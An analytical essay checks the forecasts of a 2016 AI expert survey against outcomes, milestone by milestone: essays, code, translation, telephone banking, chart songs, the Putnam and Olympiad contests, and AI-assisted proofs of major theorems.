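Much of the remaining work on running was mechanical. Honor gave Lightning long legs (about 95 cm) and a liquid-cooling system. For long races, X-Humanoid's engineers worry most about heat in the hip joints. These problems are difficult, but a company can solve them by building better parts. In August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record. Popa (2026) reported in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* that roboticists regarded sprinting as the easy part of their work.

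The late items also require far more reliability than a demonstration does. If a robot places each LEGO piece correctly 99 percent of the time and can't repair its mistakes, its chance of finishing a 1,000-piece set without an error is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. To finish half of its sets, it would need to place 99.93 percent of the pieces correctly. A short video of a robot joining bricks correctly can't distinguish between these two success rates. A robot that notices and corrects errors can manage with a lower rate, but it also has to learn how to take apart a half-built model.

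Driverless trucks and cars must be so reliable that even measuring their reliability takes a long time. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. Driverless trucks that were exactly that safe would often cover tens of millions of miles without a death, but so would trucks that were considerably more dangerous. To be 95 percent confident that its trucks were no worse than human drivers, a company would need about 270 million miles without a death. Ten trucks that each drove 100,000 miles a year would take 270 years to drive that far. A runner, by contrast, needs only one fast run to set a record, so Lightning could have fallen in every practice run and still held the fastest time.

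## Survey milestones in language, images, code and music: forecasts and outcomes

Survey milestones in language, images, code and music mostly came early, whereas in games and robotics, five of the eight whose forecast dates have passed came late. Eighteen of the survey's 32 milestones are in language, images, code and music, and the forecast dates for 13 of these have passed. Machines met nine of the 13 early, and telephone banking is late. The other three are listed below as unsettled because capable systems exist, but no well-known public test is close enough to the survey's wording to show whether they meet the milestone.

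| Milestone | Pooled median (years) | Forecast date | Closest system | Arrival date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to sort lists much longer than those in training | 6.2 | September 2022 | A DeepMind network | July 2020, if it may imitate a teacher | Early, on weak evidence |
| Answer factoid questions better than an expert with internet access | 7.2 | September 2023 | Language models with web search | By February 2023, according to Levermore | Early, on weak evidence |
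| Group images of unseen objects into classes | 7.4 | Late 2023 | Image networks | By February 2023, according to Levermore | Early |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise like a typical person | 7.8 | Spring 2024 | Whisper | September 2022 | Early |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 8 | Mid-2024 | GPT-4 | March 2023 | Early |
| Provide telephone banking as well as human operators | 8.2 | September 2024 | Banks' chatbots and voice bots | None known | Late |
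| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 | September 2024 | Codex | August 2021 | Early |
| Read text aloud like a voice actor | 9 | Mid-2025 | Speech generators | Unclear | Unsettled |
| Recognise a new object after one labelled image | 9.4 | Late 2025 | Models that handle images and text | Unclear | Unsettled |
| Write a high-school history essay | 9.6 | Early 2026 | GPT-4 | March 2023 | Early |
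| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 9.8 | Spring 2026 | Language models with web search | By February 2023, according to Levermore | Early |
| Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 10 | Mid-2026 | Whisper | Unclear | Unsettled |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 10 | Mid-2026 | ChatGPT | November 2022 | Early |
| Produce a song that passes for a given artist's | 10.8 | Spring 2027 | Song generators | None known | Open |
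| Compose a US Top 40 song | 11.4 | Late 2027 | Treblo | None known | Open |
| Show a filmed scene from a very different angle | 11.6 | Early 2028 | Neural radiance fields | By February 2023, according to Levermore | Early |
| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual document | 16.6 | Early 2033 | Gemini 1.5 | None known | Open |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 33 | Mid-2049 | Language models | None known | Open |

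If all three unsettled milestones were late, nine of the 13 would be early and four late. That is still a larger share early than in games and robotics.

The cautious answers to the fixed-years question were closer to what happened for games and robots, but the fixed-probabilities answers were closer for these 18 items. The median fixed-years answers add up to about 7.3 milestones feasible by mid-2026. The fixed-probabilities answers add up to about ten, if the chance rises in a straight line between each item's 10, 50 and 90 percent points. Machines had met at least ten by then, including the video item, whose forecast date is still ahead. Neither form of question was more accurate in general, though the fixed-probabilities form, which gave earlier forecasts, did better where progress was fast.

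### The history essay

The survey's essay milestone requires an essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". The example question given to respondents was how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution.

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, could write passable school essays when it came out in November 2022, but the best early evidence about grades came with the company's GPT-4 model in March 2023. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the American Advanced Placement exams, which high-school students take for university credit, and paid people with grading experience to mark the written answers. GPT-4 got a 5, the top mark, in US history and a 4 in world history, and both exams include essays. It got only a 2 in each of the two English exams, so the verdict would have less support if the survey had asked about English instead of history.

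The meaning of the second condition has changed since 2016, when plagiarism detectors looked for passages matching web pages, books or other students' work. Language models rarely copy long passages, so their essays usually passed. In early 2023 companies began selling detectors that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, and in April Turnitin, which sells plagiarism software to schools, added one to its product. If the survey item includes these newer detectors, an essay that met the milestone in December 2022 could have failed it in May 2023.

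Using the 2016 meaning seems fairer. The early AI detectors were also poor. OpenAI's detector caught only 26 percent of machine-written text in the company's tests, and OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023.

If GPT-4's release is taken as the arrival date, AI reached the essay milestone 2.9 years early, after 70 percent of the forecast time. The median answer to the fixed-probabilities question, seven years, was almost exactly right. The median respondent to the fixed-years question gave AI only a 25 percent chance of reaching the milestone within ten years.

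### Quicksort, with and without the name

The Python item requires a system to write concise, efficient and readable code for "simple algorithms like quicksort". Quicksort is a standard way to sort a list by picking one element, putting the smaller elements before it and the larger ones after it, and repeating this on each part.

In August 2021 OpenAI released Codex, a language model further trained on public code. Codex solved 28.8 percent of 164 short programming problems on the first attempt, and it could easily handle a request for quicksort. If Codex counts as reaching the milestone, the milestone came 3.1 years early, after 62 percent of the forecast time had passed.

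The survey's system, however, gets only a specification of what counts as a sorted list and several examples of lists "undergoing sorting by quicksort", not a request for quicksort. It therefore has to work out the procedure from the steps and write it as code. Codex had also seen many copies of quicksort during training, and a strict reader could object that "given only" rules this out.

The objection is a good reason to doubt the 2021 date, but a weaker reason to doubt that the milestone was met early. Language models improved a great deal between 2021 and September 2024, and recognising quicksort from its intermediate steps is fairly easy for a system that knows the algorithm well. Recognising an algorithm the system had never seen would be much harder, and it is unclear from the phrase "like quicksort" whether the survey meant that.

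The pooled median forecast was 8.2 years, even though the median respondent to both the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years questions put the 50 percent chance at ten years. This can happen because Grace and colleagues averaged whole probability curves. People who expected the code within a few years were presumably almost certain of it by year eight, while people who expected a longer wait still gave it some chance, so the average curve passed 50 percent sooner than the typical respondent's curve did.

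A separate item requires a system to learn to sort lists much longer than any in its training set "without being given the form of the solution". In July 2020, DeepMind researchers described a network that correctly sorted lists of every length they tried, using fewer operations than quicksort. But the network had started by imitating an ordinary sorting algorithm, which arguably gave it the form of the solution. If imitation is not allowed, the milestone may well have arrived later than forecast.

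### Translation by an amateur's standard

Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in September 2016, three months after the survey closed. In March 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that raters scored their system's translations of Chinese news as highly as those of professionals. The raters had judged single sentences, though. Professional translators preferred the human versions when other researchers showed them whole documents.

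The survey sets a lower standard for translation quality than Microsoft's, because the machine only has to match someone who is fluent in both languages but "unskilled at translation". However, it requires a wider range, since the machine has to do this for most types of text and most popular languages, including Czech, Chinese and Arabic.

Researchers seldom test machines against untrained bilinguals, since few clients would hire one to translate. In the closest comparison, published in 2024, Jianhao Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4 made about as many errors as junior translators and more than the two more experienced groups. GPT-4 also did worse in languages with less training data.

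A junior translator is probably at least as good as a fluent amateur, so GPT-4 most likely met the survey's standard for the major languages when it was released in March 2023. That was 1.3 years before the forecast date, 84 percent of the way from the survey to that date. Failures on poetry and jokes, the usual counterexamples to claims about machine translation, wouldn't put it below the standard, because an untrained bilingual isn't good at translating those either.

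This verdict could still be wrong for some languages. Nobody ran the comparison for all the popular ones before mid-2024, and results for one language pair may not hold for another.

### Telephone banking

The telephone banking milestone is the only one of the 13 that good evidence shows is late. It requires a machine to provide telephone banking as well as human operators do, "without annoying customers more than humans". This includes one-off tasks such as ordering a replacement card or explaining part of the bank's website.

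The strongest claim before September 2024 came from Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and that customers were as satisfied as with human staff. But the chats were typed, customers with harder problems could still reach a person, and Klarna had an interest in a good result. In May 2025 its chief executive said the company had put too much weight on cost and quality had suffered, and Klarna began hiring people for customer service again.

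An Australian case is closer to the survey's wording. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank introduced a voice bot for telephone enquiries and announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs. It reversed the decision that August, after the staff union said calls were increasing, and admitted it had misjudged how many people it needed.

Tests from the time also suggest that the technology wasn't ready to handle customers' bank accounts. In June 2024 Sierra, a company that makes customer service software, published a benchmark in which models had to help simulated customers of a shop and an airline, look up their records and follow each business's rules. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks. When it had to complete the same shop task eight times in a row, it succeeded less than a quarter of the time.

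Models have become far more reliable since, and a well-resourced lab could perhaps meet the service half of the condition by now. The annoyance half, however, depends on how customers feel about machines. Gartner reported in July 2024 that 64 percent of customers would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Some of them were probably thinking of bad chatbots, but others may be annoyed by any machine, however good, unless the fact that it is a machine is hidden from them.

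### Questions, speech and images

Two of the question-answering items compare the machine with an expert who has internet access. One covers simple facts, such as how many species of lizard live in Great Britain. An expert with a search engine will get nearly all such questions right, so a machine can hardly do better except by being quicker. Language models in early 2023 also made factual mistakes, including one in Google's first advertisement for its chatbot Bard. Levermore accepted this item as met by February 2023, which is generous unless speed counts.

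The other expert comparison covers open-ended questions, such as what it means if the lights dim when the microwave comes on. A model can outperform experts here by explaining more clearly. By December 2021, OpenAI had a model that searched the web and wrote answers with references. Raters preferred its answers 56 percent of the time to those of hired researchers, who used the same search tool but were not experts on each topic. For questions with no definite answer, such as how safe it is to see a chiropractor, the survey's milestone requires only "good answers", with no comparison to experts. ChatGPT gave such answers in November 2022, more than three and a half years before the forecast date.

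OpenAI's Whisper, released in September 2022, fairly clearly met the transcription milestone. It was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. On a varied set of recordings, it made only slightly more errors than professional transcribers, and the milestone required only the level of a typical person.

It is harder to say whether a machine has read aloud so well that an expert listener can't tell it from a voice actor. By December 2017 Google had a system that ordinary listeners rated at 4.53 out of 5 for naturalness on short sentences, against 4.58 for recordings of a professional. A passage with dialogue, irony and changes of pace would give an expert many more chances to recognize the machine, and the survey doesn't specify how long the passage must be.

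The item on subtitled films is unsettled because its wording is ambiguous. The system learns from "films with subtitles in the new language", where "in the new language" could describe either the films or the subtitles. If the speech is in the new language and the subtitles are in English, the subtitles are translations, and a system can learn from them much as Whisper learned to translate speech into English. If the subtitles are in the new language too, the system has no translations and must learn what the words mean from the pictures and its knowledge of other languages, which is far harder.

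Recognising an object after one labelled image is hard to test because the object must be new to the model. The survey's example was a platypus, but platypuses appear in the training data of any model trained on billions of captioned pictures. A proper test would need photographs, in many settings, of objects that did not exist when the model was trained, and people would need to take the same test.

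Levermore accepted the video item as met five years before its forecast date of early 2028. Neural radiance fields, introduced in 2020, learn from ordinary photographs of a scene how much light comes from each point in each direction, and can then draw the scene from positions where no camera stood.

Translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document, a milestone not yet reached, also looks closer than its forecast date of 2033. In early 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. The survey's milestone is harder, however, because the system would have to work out the grammar for itself and match a team of experts.

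### Songs on the American charts

The survey's song milestone requires an AI system to produce a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" and output all of it as an audio file. Top 40 most naturally means the first 40 places on the Billboard Hot 100, which combines streaming, radio play and sales. The forecast date is late 2027.

AI-generated music had reached minor American charts by late 2025. That November, "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads. Semancik (2025), in *Your new favorite band may be AI*, noted that this was less remarkable than a place on the Hot 100. The difference is large because few people still pay for downloads. A song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on the country downloads chart, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026).

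"Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, has come closest to the milestone so far. By 4 August 2026 it had risen to No. 58 on the Hot 100, 18 places short of the top 40. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated* (2026) calls it the first AI-generated hit on that chart.

People dispute how much of "Rubberz" was made by a machine. The producer Medasin argued that the program Treblo had generated all of it. He showed that Treblo could reproduce the vocal style and tended to repeat phrases from the lyrics, and he found the program's former name in the filename of an early snippet. Stereogum then ran the song through Treblo's newly released detector, which classed it as very likely Treblo's work. The company behind Treblo says the detector's false alarm rate is below one in 10,000, and one of its founders said someone appeared to have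 used the model for the song.

Flexin had denied all this for months. Catlin (2026) reported in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer* that he then admitted to using AI but maintained that it had nothing to do with the recording. Medasin says Flexin layered his own voice over Treblo's output to make it look real. If so, the AI did nearly all the musical work, and "Rubberz" would be a fair test of the survey item despite the extra vocals. But Flexin was already known as a member of the group Shoreline Mafia, so an unknown person uploading the same file would have started with a much smaller audience.

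A South Korean song climbed higher on its chart, but people did more of the work. "The Adult I Dreamed Of" reached No. 1 on the Top 100 of the streaming service Melon on 13 November 2026 and was still there a week later. According to The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026), its two producers used the program Suno for the vocals, while people planned, wrote and edited the song. It doesn't meet the survey item because it charted in the wrong country and people composed it. Its success does show that a song with a synthetic voice can appeal to a mass audience.

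The survey milestone is a song good enough for the chart, but a good song can miss the chart for reasons unrelated to how it sounds. *The ‘Puerto Rico Song’ Is the Song of the Summer* (Wexler, June 2026) described how an AI-made song had spread across the internet, but popularity in short videos is not the same as a high place on the Hot 100. A weak song can also become a hit because people are arguing about it, and months of argument over whether "Rubberz" was machine-made probably increased its streams.

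Chart rules may soon matter more than either. In July 2026 Universal, Sony and Warner proposed that a song should qualify for charts only if a human primarily created it and any AI tool used was properly licensed. *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards* (Houghton, 2026) reported that leading independent labels also supported common rules. *Australia bans AI-generated music* (McGuirk, 2026) reported that Australia has already restricted its charts to "substantially human made" music.

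If Billboard adopted and enforced the labels' rule, no song could openly meet the survey item, because the item requires a machine to compose the song and the rule requires a person to. A machine might still compose a song good enough to chart, but nobody could use the chart to prove it. The milestone could then count as late after its forecast date in late 2027, even if the respondents were right about the technology.

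Enforcement would be difficult. Kielty (2026), in *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds*, reports that people who submitted AI-generated or AI-assisted tracks labelled about a third of them as human-made, which would be roughly 13 percent of all new releases. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), an opinion piece, adds that the new rules apply only to the recording, regardless of who wrote the song. A singer could record a song written entirely by a machine and stay on the chart. That recording wouldn't count for the survey either, because the survey requires the machine to produce the audio.

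The large number of releases also makes a single hit less impressive. If each machine-made song had a one in a million chance of reaching the top 40 and people released five million of them in a year, about five would get there on average, even though a typical song would have almost no chance. The survey item requires only one success, so people can meet it by releasing enough songs.

The item on imitating a given artist, forecast for spring 2027, is judged by experienced listeners rather than by chart success. The best-known attempt, "Heart on My Sleeve", fooled many people in April 2023 into thinking that Drake and the Weeknd had made it, but a person had written and sung it and used AI only to change the voices. In late 2025 the streaming service Deezer reported that 97 percent of 9,000 people could not tell fully machine-made songs from human ones in a short test. Those people were a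 general audience listening to unfamiliar music, and a Taylor Swift fan who knows every album would be much harder to fool. The companies behind the large song generators also try to block requests that name an artist, so a public test may take a while.

### The bestseller

The respondents expected a machine to write a New York Times bestseller in 33 years, by mid-2049. This was by far the longest forecast among these 18 items, and the median respondent to the fixed-years question gave it a 1 percent chance of happening within ten years. Those ten years have passed, and no machine-written novel is known to have made the list.

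Novels with some machine-written text have done well. Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, a leading Japanese literary award, in January 2024. She said about 5 percent of her winning novel came word for word from ChatGPT, which would make ChatGPT closer to a source of quotations than to an author. The survey gives no threshold for how much the machine must contribute, so a novel that a machine drafted but a person outlined and edited would cause the same argument as "Rubberz".

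Some evidence about quality comes from shorter passages. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked trained writers and language models to imitate prize-winning authors in up to 450 words. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models worked from instructions alone. After the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's passages. But a novel is about 200 times as long and has to sustain its plot and characters throughout.

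A book also needs a publisher, or at least wide distribution, to make the New York Times best-seller list. The Times does not track e-books sold by only one retailer, which excludes many self-published books on Amazon, where machine-written titles are most common. A publisher that suspects a manuscript is machine-written may refuse it whatever its quality.

However, a celebrity's novel can become a bestseller because of the author's name, and the public might never learn that a machine wrote it, so the milestone could be reached secretly before it is reached publicly. The wording also allows for a short story, although single short stories rarely appear on the bestseller list. If the milestone is reached publicly in the next few years, the forecast will have been about 20 years too late, which would be one of the largest errors in the survey.

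### One invention, six early milestones

In 2016 a company that wanted to translate text, answer questions and write code would have built a different system for each. A large language model does all three, and it can write history essays without a separate system for them. Its developers train a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of books, web pages and code, and then train it further to follow instructions. The network has to learn something about translation to predict the next word of a French sentence that follows its English original, and something about programming to predict the next line of a program.

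Six of the nine "early" verdicts are based on this kind of system: those for the essay, the Python code, the translation item and the three question-answering items. Respondents' forecasts for these six milestones spanned almost three years, from September 2023 to mid-2026. The milestones seem to have arrived within about 19 months, between August 2021 and March 2023, because they had the same cause.

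Respondents could hardly have known this, because Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind these models, in June 2017, a year after the survey. The survey also asked about each task separately, so respondents had no way to express such a connection.

Treating the six milestones as separate tests could overstate the evidence that the respondents were too cautious, because all six may have depended on a single development. Suppose that in 2016 there was an even chance that someone would develop a system like this by 2023, and that it would reach all six milestones. The chance of all six being early was then one in two, compared with one in 64 for six unrelated milestones that each had an even chance.

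The effect can be put into a formula. If n outcomes each vary by the same amount and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as uncertain as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.1, the 18 items are worth about 6.7 independent tests. With 0.3 they are worth three, and with 0.5 fewer than two. Nobody can measure the correlation from a single survey, and it is surely higher between two question-answering items than between sorting lists and writing a bestseller. But even a low value removes most of the apparent sample.

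If the 13 items were independent and each was equally likely to arrive early or late, nine or more would arrive early about 13 percent of the time, so even then the result is only weak evidence that the forecasters were too cautious. If the three unsettled items also turned out to be early, the probability would fall to about one in 600, but this would not be decisive if the items were correlated.

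Even the early items that did not depend on language models share some causes with those that did. Whisper also uses a transformer, and progress in speech, images and text all drew on cheaper computing and larger collections of data. Robots gained less from these collections. The eight dated items in games and robotics have less in common with each other, so they may be about as useful for assessing the respondents' judgment as these 13.

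## Mathematics and science milestones: forecasts and outcomes

The survey's other three milestones are about mathematics and science, and two of them were forecast to take the longest of all 32. All three forecast dates are still in the future, so these milestones are useful mainly for measuring how far off the forecasts were.

| Milestone | Pooled median (years) | Forecast date | Closest system | Arrival date | Verdict |
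|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 33.8 | Spring 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 and AxiomProver | Late 2025 | Early |
| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top journals, and choose what to prove | 43.4 | Late 2059 | OpenAI's internal model | None known | Open, but largely met |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 14.8 | Spring 2031 | Language models that run experiments | None known | Open, but probably feasible |

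Respondents' forecasts for Go had differed widely between the two forms of question, but their median forecasts for the Putnam were decades away under both. AI Impacts reports that the median answer to the fixed-probabilities question was a 50 percent chance within 35 years. The median answers to the fixed-years question were a 5 percent chance within ten years and a 50 percent chance within 50.

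### The Putnam competition

The Putnam, run by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), is a six-hour written exam with 12 problems worth ten points each. At least half of entrants don't completely solve any problem. MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) gives a median score of 2 for the 4,335 students who took it on 6 December 2025. The top score was 110 out of 120. A year earlier it was 90, according to MIT News' *Five years, five triumphs*.

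On 27 November 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 on the 2024 exam, the earliest well-known machine score above the best student's. However, the exam was almost a year old, so its solutions could have been in the training data, and the model did not have to finish in six hours.

AxiomProver, built by the company Axiom Math, attempted the 2025 Putnam exam when the exam was new. It writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the system solved eight problems by the end of the competition and the other four in the following days. It would have scored 80 within the competition time, well below the best student, and 120 with the extra days. One problem took it 185 minutes, while students get three hours for each set of six.

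VentureBeat's *Nous Research just released Nomos 1, an open-source AI that ranks second* reported a third score, 87 on the 2025 exam, which would have put Nomos 1 second among the 2024 entrants. That comparison makes the score look better than it was, because top scores were higher in 2025 and that year's best student scored 23 points more than Nomos 1.

The wait was about 9.4 years instead of the forecast 33.8, whether the DeepSeek or the AxiomProver result counts as the arrival. That is an error of −24.4 years and a ratio of actual to forecast wait of 0.28. Even if meeting a stricter standard, with a new exam and the six-hour limit, had taken another year, the respondents would have been more than 23 years too pessimistic. Among the individual Go forecasts, only Piet Hut's missed by more years. Relative to the forecast wait, however, the Putnam forecast was more accurate than Rémi Coulom's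 guess about Go, which had a ratio of 0.17.

### Gold at the Olympiad

Forecasters gave more precise predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students with six problems worth seven points each. In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, were arguing about whether AI progress would be gradual or abrupt, and looked for a question on which their forecasts would differ. Christiano, who expected gradual progress, gave a chance of under 8 percent that an AI would be able to win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave a chance of over 16 percent.

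The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same achievement in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The experts' median date for a gold medal was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035.

In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, exactly the threshold for gold. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that OpenAI's system worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet or tools, and that three former medallists graded its proofs. The Olympiad's own graders marked DeepMind's proofs.

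| Forecaster | Median date | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | None | Under 8% | At least 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky | None | Over 16% | At most 0.71 |
| Tournament experts | 2030 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2035 | 2.3% | 0.95 |

Gold took three years from mid-2022, while the experts had forecast eight and the superforecasters 13, so the ratios of actual to forecast time were 0.38 and 0.23. Despite having six more years of evidence, the superforecasters were proportionally about as far off as respondents to the 2016 survey had been about the Putnam.

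Yudkowsky's forecast was the best, but he also thought an AI was unlikely to win gold. The result was at least twice as probable on his view as on Christiano's, so someone who had found their views equally plausible should now favor Yudkowsky's by two to one. This is weak evidence for abrupt progress. If no AI had won gold, that would have favored Christiano's view by only about 92 to 84.

The 2025 result was also close. Both systems failed on the sixth problem, and each would have missed gold with one point fewer. If both had missed, the milestone would probably have been delayed by only a year, because a model from the Chinese company RedNote got a perfect score in July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

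### Theorems for the top journals

Contest organizers choose problems that have known solutions and that a good student can solve in a few hours. The survey's theorem milestone is much harder because it requires a system to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, and to come up with those theorems as well.

In about half a year, AI systems went from resolving one fairly famous open problem to resolving several of the most famous ones. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), an unreleased model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 6 October, the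 company published results on 372 open problems.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, open since 1859, is that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on a single line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof checkers.

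Two more results came in the first week of December. Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space maps some nonzero, smaller closed subspace into itself. Claude proved the answer is no by constructing a counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Two days later, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the proof constructs spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

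Theorems like these are clearly important enough for a top journal. The invariant subspace paper is five pages long, but the Riemann proof isn't publishable in its present form because nobody has a version that people can read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce a readable version passed 250,000 pages.

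The October release is the best test of "routinely" because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that 63 percent of the 372 results are full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 6 percent of those attempted. The model does much better when a problem is known to have a manageable answer. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model in a June test answered six or seven of ten research questions.

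Human mathematicians also fail to solve nearly every open problem they try, so a 94 percent failure rate doesn't rule out calling the successes routine. The number of good theorems is a better test than the failure rate. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, publishes a few dozen papers a year. If only one in ten of the full solutions were good enough for it, a single release would have produced 23 such papers.

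The cost was also low. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost about 17 times that, or $1,700 to $17,000. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

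The October results are better evidence than the Riemann proof for the "autonomously" part of the milestone. A single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The Navier–Stokes solution took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes how OpenAI's staff helped their model with prompts in an earlier round of the ten-question test. The Riemann proof, the most famous of these results, was a collaboration. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end.

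Nobody has clearly met the condition of "generating the theorems to prove". People had posed all of the famous problems, most of them decades ago, and OpenAI gave its model the 4,000 problems it tried in October. A computer can easily generate true statements that nobody has proved before, but almost all are dull, and journals reject dull theorems even when the proofs are correct.

The October results include some theorems that nobody had asked for. About 100 of the 372 settle only special cases of the original problem, and if the model was working from one prompt, it presumably chose those cases itself. Another result rules out zeros of Riemann's zeta function across a quarter of the strip where they could have been. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called this a strong intermediate result that "no one ever imagined" proving separately from the full Riemann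 hypothesis. But both kinds of theorem partly answer someone else's question, which is a different skill from choosing a worthwhile new one.

This milestone therefore remains open as worded. If a judge waived the last condition and accepted the October release, the wait would be 10.3 years against a forecast of 43.4, an error of −33.1 years and a ratio of 0.24. Feasibility is an even easier standard. A fair test would let a model choose its own subjects and submit the papers to top journals, though refereeing can take more than a year.

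Forecasts made shortly before the Riemann proof were also too pessimistic. Williams reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. His remark, like Hut's about Go, may be getting attention only because it was wrong. After the Navier–Stokes solution, superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. This is better evidence, but it is a single forecast. OpenAI's mathematicians were surprised too, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

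### The laws of a virtual world

The science milestone requires a system to spend time in a virtual world and then write down the differential equations that govern that world. Grace and colleagues gave respondents the example of a system that experiments with a ball in a game engine and works out Newton's laws of motion.

Part of this was possible before the survey. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published a program that found equations for a double pendulum from recordings of its movement. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity from 30 years of data on the orbits of the planets and moons. In both cases people had chosen what to measure and collected the data, but the survey's system has to run its own experiments.

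A current language model could complete the example with the ball without experimenting on the ball, because physics textbooks contain Newton's laws. A proper test requires a world with unfamiliar laws. In 2025, Tianshi Zheng and colleagues built such a test, NewtonBench, by altering known laws in 324 tasks. Language models chose which experiments to run. The best models found many of the altered laws, but they did much worse when the system was complicated or the measurements were noisy.

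The laws in NewtonBench are mostly formulas for a single quantity, such as a force. Deriving the differential equation from the force takes one line for a single ball, but is much harder for a world full of interacting objects. The survey doesn't specify how complicated the virtual world has to be. No well-known demonstration covers a whole world, so the milestone stays open, but models have improved greatly since 2025 and a well-resourced lab could probably meet it for a simple world within a year. If so, the median fixed-probabilities answer of ten years was about right, and the pooled median of 14.8 years was somewhat too long.

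### Why the mathematics forecasts missed by so much

Respondents seem to have judged the tasks partly by how hard they are for people. Far more people can play Angry Birds well than can do well on the Putnam, and respondents expected machines to beat the best Angry Birds players about 30 years before matching the best Putnam entrants. Instead, machines matched the top Putnam scores while still trailing ordinary people at Angry Birds.

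Much of the surprise came from general language models, as it did with essays, translation and code. DeepMind's system for the 2024 Olympiad used two tools designed for rigorous proof, and people had to translate the problems for it. A year later the company used a language model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, which a DeepMind researcher called a "big paradigm shift" in *DeepMind and OpenAI models solve maths* (2025). OpenAI's Olympiad model was also general. Willison quotes Noam Brown, who helped build Pluribus before joining OpenAI, contrasting it with earlier Go and poker systems, which researchers had built for a single game. Anyone who assumed in 2016 that a Putnam system would need its own project had good reason to expect a long wait, since few labs would have paid for one.

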